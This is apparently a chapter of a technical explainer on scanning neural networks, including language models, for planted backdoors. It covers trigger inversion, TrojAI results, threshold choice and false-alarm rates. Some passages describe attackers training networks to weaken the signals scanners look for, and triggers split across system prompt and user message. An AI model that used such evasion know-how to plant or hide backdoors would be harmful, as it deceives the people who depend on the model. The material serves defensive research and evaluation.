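Neural Cleanse and K-Arm start their search from the pixels, so they don't depend on how the network stores the backdoor. Running either one alongside ABS could catch some of these cases, provided the trigger meets that method's assumptions. BAN, which disturbs all the neurons together, is another option.

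### Several triggers share a target

According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion can also struggle when several triggers lead to the same target. If each trigger works alone, the scanner needs to find only one to flag the network correctly. But a user who blocks the reconstructed trigger may believe the problem is solved while the others still work. Repeating the search from different starting points can reveal them if it keeps returning clearly different patterns for the same class.

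Triggers that work only in combination are harder to detect, because finding just one of them has no effect. Cheng and colleagues tested backdoors that activate when two ordinary objects, such as a traffic light and a sign, are in the same scene. ODSCAN still found 39 of 40, because the pictures already contained one object and it could build a patch that resembled the other.

In language models, BAIT avoids the problem by searching for the planted reply. Reese and colleagues describe tests on 125 models, many with a backdoor that needed one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods that searched for triggers.

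### The attacker knows the scanner

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can train a network to weaken the signs the scanner looks for. Liu and colleagues tested ABS against three attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10. They strengthened the attacks until accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by more than 3%, and the triggers always worked. ABS still detected all the attacked networks, but it had to build triggers for the top 40 suspect neurons instead of the top 10.

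Testing 40 suspect neurons makes the trigger-building stage about four times as long. On the 110-layer photo classifier, it would rise from 1,000 seconds to roughly 4,000. A longer list also gives ABS more chances to build a natural trigger, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many clean networks it would flag with 40 suspects. Even 40 is not always enough, since the neuron that carried the backdoor in one TrojAI network ranked 134th.

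Cheng and colleagues also tested ODSCAN against attackers who interfere with its search, which concentrates on boxes with a high confidence in the target class. The rebuilt triggers worked on every picture in all four backdoored detectors, but in three of them the confidence was below 0.8, and in one it was 0.50. Cheng and colleagues count this as a success because the confidence in a clean detector was 0.002. Under ODSCAN's standard rule, however, those three detectors would pass as clean. Lowering the limit to 0.49 would catch them but also admit more of the adversarial patches that the confidence test is meant to exclude.

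## Setting a threshold and judging a scanner's error rates

Lowering ODSCAN's confidence limit would catch more backdoored object detectors but could also flag more clean ones. Every scanner that compares a score with a threshold faces this trade-off. In the earlier AUC example, three backdoored models scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are the errors at five thresholds:

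| Threshold | Backdoored models missed, of 3 | Clean models flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 |

Raising the threshold can only turn alarms into passes, so it can remove correct detections as well as false alarms. Here, thresholds of 0.35 and 0.7 each cause one fewer error than 0.5, which may seem neutral. The choice between those two depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Someone comparing a dozen free downloads loses little by discarding a clean model, but a company that has paid for weeks of training loses much more.

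### Where thresholds come from

Neural Cleanse uses an anomaly index of 2 as its threshold for every network. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) treats this kind of threshold as a 95% confidence level, which should give a false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate depends on how mask sizes vary in clean networks. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), a study of backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the network, found that a threshold of 2 sometimes gave very high false positive rates. It therefore reports AUCs, but also shows that they can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. With false alarms limited to at most 10% of clean networks, Neural Cleanse would have detected no backdoored networks in 9 of the 36 attack settings.

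Other scanners need labelled networks to set the threshold. For ABS and K-Arm, the 2025 comparison adjusted the threshold in each test to keep the false positive rate at 5%. A threshold set this way may not suit other networks. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) found that the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse and two other scanners were no longer the best choice when the network design or dataset changed. Its experiments used a new threshold for each combination of design and dataset, chosen using 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks.

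It is also possible to set a threshold from clean models alone. *IDEA* (2026) does this for a detector that watches software agents while they work, and the same rule would suit a scanner. With n clean scores and a desired false positive rate α, the threshold is the score at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest. For a 5% rate and 19 clean models, the position is 19, so the threshold is the highest clean score. With ten clean models the position is 11, which doesn't exist, so ten models are too few to set a 5% threshold by this rule. A 1% threshold needs at least 99.

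Researchers often have only a few clean models for setting a threshold. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) sets its threshold just high enough to flag none of four clean adapters, so the false positive rate on those four is zero by construction. The paper warns that other clean adapters might score higher.

Even with separate test models, a small sample of clean models leaves a lot of uncertainty about the false positive rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's language model scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. *IDEA* gives its false positive rates with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well. Applied to the Microsoft scanner's results, this method gives a 95% interval of 0 to 25% for the false positive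 rate and about 74% to 96% for the detection rate.

### Tuning Neural Cleanse

Changing how a scanner searches can shift its errors just as moving the threshold does. Liu and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse on their CIFAR-10 networks, using one picture per class. They varied the success rate a trigger had to reach, the learning rate, and a multiplier that affects the balance between misclassification and trigger size. The table compares the standard settings with the changes that had the largest effects:

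| Network and setting | Patches and faint patterns found | Filters found | Clean networks judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, standard | 27% | 17% | 100% |
| VGG, multiplier cut from 2 to 1 | 60% | 33% | 72% |
| NiN, standard | 40% | 17% | 85% |
| NiN, multiplier cut from 2 to 1 | 47% | 17% | 35% |
| ResNet, standard | 7% | 17% | 85% |
| ResNet, learning rate raised from 0.1 to 1 | 40% | 67% | 70% |

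On VGG, the lower multiplier more than doubled detection of patches and faint patterns, to 60%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0 to 28%. The average of the detection rate and the accuracy on clean networks therefore rose only from 63.5% to 66%.

The same change did more harm than good on NiN, where it raised detection by seven points but made Neural Cleanse flag 65% of clean networks. The higher learning rate on ResNet helped more, especially for filters. But nobody could have predicted these differences without a set of labelled networks of each design, and Liu and colleagues found the best settings by looking at the results.

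### How TrojAI tested scanners

The TrojAI programme avoided this problem by testing scanners on networks that the scanners' designers had never seen. Its organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Most rounds had a public training set, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the hidden models on its own machines. Teams could submit a packaged scanner about every 12 hours, and NIST ran it without internet access.

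This prevented the teams from examining the test models by hand, but they could still learn something from each submission's score, so the holdout set served as a check. Later rounds also released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage scanners that would work in unfamiliar settings.

Each scanner had to output the probability that a model had a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these probabilities mainly by cross-entropy, the same logarithmic loss that Neural Cleanse uses for misclassification. A scanner's score is its average loss over all models, so lower is better. A scanner that always outputs 50% gets 0.69. If a scanner gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, the correct answer has a probability of 10% and the loss is 2.3. At 99.9%, the loss is 6.9. Both outputs would flag the model, but the loss is three times as large for the more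 confident mistake.

Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities to lower their cross-entropy. In the round on malicious PDF files, one submission gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92, and had the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another had the highest AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244. If half of the 120 test models were clean, a scanner giving the first submission's two answers would get the same scores by catching all 60 backdoored models and flagging 5 of the 60 clean ones. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure because AUC depends only on how the scanner ranks the models.

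### Results by round

The final report lists the results of trigger inversion for three teams in 17 rounds. The teams were from Purdue University, where researchers developed ABS, K-Arm and PICCOLO, from Indiana University, and from SRI. Each entry gives the AUC, followed by the cross-entropy in brackets:

| Round | Test models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
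| Images, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
| Images, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
| Images, February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
| Reviews, March 2021 | 504 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| Reviews, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
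| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| Text summary round, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | 216 | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |
| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | 238 | – | – | 1.00 (0.11) |
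| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | – | – | 1.00 (0.06) |
| Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | – | – | 0.99 (0.29) |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | – | – | 0.71 (0.65) |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 (0.32) | – | 1.00 (0.28) |

Purdue's results stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 in its four image rounds. Indiana's AUC fell to 0.61 in the last of the three image rounds it has results for. Its results on reviews also fell, from 0.95 to 0.79 within a month, although the task was the same.

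Indiana's entry for August 2020 shows how much overconfidence can raise cross-entropy. Its AUC of 0.71 means the scanner ordered the networks better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 is about nine times what it would have been with an answer of 50% for every network. If the scanner gave only near-certain answers and half the networks had backdoors, an AUC of 0.71 would mean that 29% of its answers were wrong. Each wrong answer would then need a cross-entropy of about 21 to produce an average of 6.19, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about one in two billion. Had the scanner instead assigned a probability of 71% to each answer it was nearly certain of, its cross-entropy would have been 0.60, with the same AUC.

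A user who wants only a yes or no may not care about this. But such a scanner could badly mislead someone who reads "99.9% likely to be clean" and skips further checks.

### A perfect score and an unsolved problem

Two teams have an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language model round, yet the same report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge. These findings are compatible, partly because the round had only 12 test models. If six were clean and six had backdoors, a random ordering would separate them perfectly only once in 924 tries on average, so the scanners probably detected something real. But a scanner that flagged none of the six clean models could plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 46%. An AUC of 1 also doesn't show where to set the threshold.

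The backdoors were also relatively easy to detect. Their triggers were very reliable, and the same scanners did much worse on models with weaker triggers. The organisers had planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning existing models, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier when the original model is available. They expect attackers, unlike the organisers, to use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers, which leaves far more possibilities to search.

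A larger round in October 2024 had 136 test models trained to follow instructions. The submitted scanners had AUCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0, so their probabilities scored worse than a constant guess of 50%. BAIT, which searches for the planted reply, did far better in a separate test, so the poor results may partly reflect which methods the teams submitted. The two language model rounds provide little evidence about the largest models in use, because the largest model in the programme had nine billion parameters.

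### Overfitting and sensitivity to settings

A scanner can also do well in one round because its designers fitted it to that round. To measure this, Reese and colleagues took the scanners from three image rounds, held from August 2020 to February 2021, and ran each on the networks from the other two. Purdue's scanners from the first two of these rounds did poorly on networks from the last. Its scanners from the last round did well on networks from the first and reasonably well on those from the second. SRI's scanners from the last round did well on that round's networks but not on the earlier ones. Purdue's progress suggests seeing more kinds of network helped its team build more general scanners.

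Scanners often did better on the public training networks than on the hidden ones. In the February 2021 round, three early Purdue submissions did very well on the training set but poorly on the hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the training set but much better on the hidden sets, and met the round's target. Results on the test and holdout sets were similar, so the teams hadn't gained much by learning from their test scores.

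The scanner's own settings matter too. Reese and colleagues examined a scanner from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) that trains decision trees on labelled networks and had an AUC of 0.987. They retrained it with 128 values of one setting at a time, leaving the others at their recommended values, and ran each version on 59 clean and 60 backdoored networks. The error rates, averaged over all 128 values and calculated from their counts, were:

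| Setting varied | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Features available to each tree | 27% | 14% |
| Learning rate | 9% | 11% |
| Number of trees | 9% | 3% |
| Depth of trees | 8% | 3% |
| Smallest group a tree may split | 2% | 1% |
| Smallest group at the end of a branch | 1% | 1% |

A careful designer would not choose some of these values, so the averages overstate the risk in normal use. But the averages do show which settings are risky to change casually. A second scanner, from Purdue's team, was also most sensitive to the learning rate.

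How the suspect model was trained can also affect a scanner's accuracy. Across rounds, accuracy depended more on details such as the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate than on which familiar architecture the model used. Consistent with this, Khilar found false alarms on clean language models trained with a lower learning rate than the rest. A false positive rate measured on models from a single training procedure may not hold for a model from an unknown source.

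### When backdoors are rare

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors. Among models that people actually download, the share is unknown but probably much lower. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and has a false positive rate of 10%. A scan of 100,000 models would then give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
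| Clean models | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |

Of the 10,080 alarms, 90 are real, or about 0.9%. With the same scanner and a collection in which half the models had backdoors, 90% of the alarms would be real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and r is the share of models with backdoors.

The share of models that have a backdoor, r, is easy to overlook. Even if Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor and wrongly flagged only 5% of clean models, just 2% of its alarms would be real if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues write that a model with an anomaly index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but the 95% is how often clean models pass.

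The scan is still useful. An alarm raises the chance of a backdoor ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, and a pass lowers it to about one in 9,000. An alarm at this level would rarely justify accusing the model's publisher, but it does justify a closer look, such as testing the rebuilt trigger on new inputs or using EX-RAY to check it for natural features.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help most if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes. In that case, a second scanner with the same error rates would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and 999 of the 9,990 clean ones, so 7.5% of the remaining alarms would be real. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a strong natural feature such as a deer's antlers can cause both scanners to flag the same clean model.

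For half the alarms to be real after a single scan, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with a 95% interval that its rate is no higher than even 0.1%, a scanner would have to check about 3,700 clean models without a false alarm. Most TrojAI rounds had fewer than 300 clean test models.

### What a scan report should state

A verdict of "clean" or "backdoored" is hard to use without the evidence behind the scanner's error rates. A report on a downloaded photo classifier could include these details, with invented figures:

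| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models tested | 200 clean and 200 backdoored photo classifiers of the same design, none of them used to set the threshold |
| Threshold | REASR above 88%, chosen beforehand on 300 other clean classifiers |
| False positive rate | 6 of 200, or 3% (95% interval 1–6%) |
| False negative rate | 30 of 200, or 15% (95% interval 10–21%) |
| Trigger types covered | Patches of up to 6% of the picture that work on every class; no filters, warps or triggers for a single source class |
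| Compute used | Ten suspect neurons, five minutes on one graphics processor |

If the scan covers several types of trigger, the report should give a false negative rate for each, since an average could hide a type that the scanner nearly always misses. The compute entry should describe the search as well as how long it took, because a scan of 10 suspect neurons can miss a backdoor that a scan of 40 would find. With both error rates, users can put their own estimate of how common backdoors are into the formula and calculate the probability that a flagged model has one.
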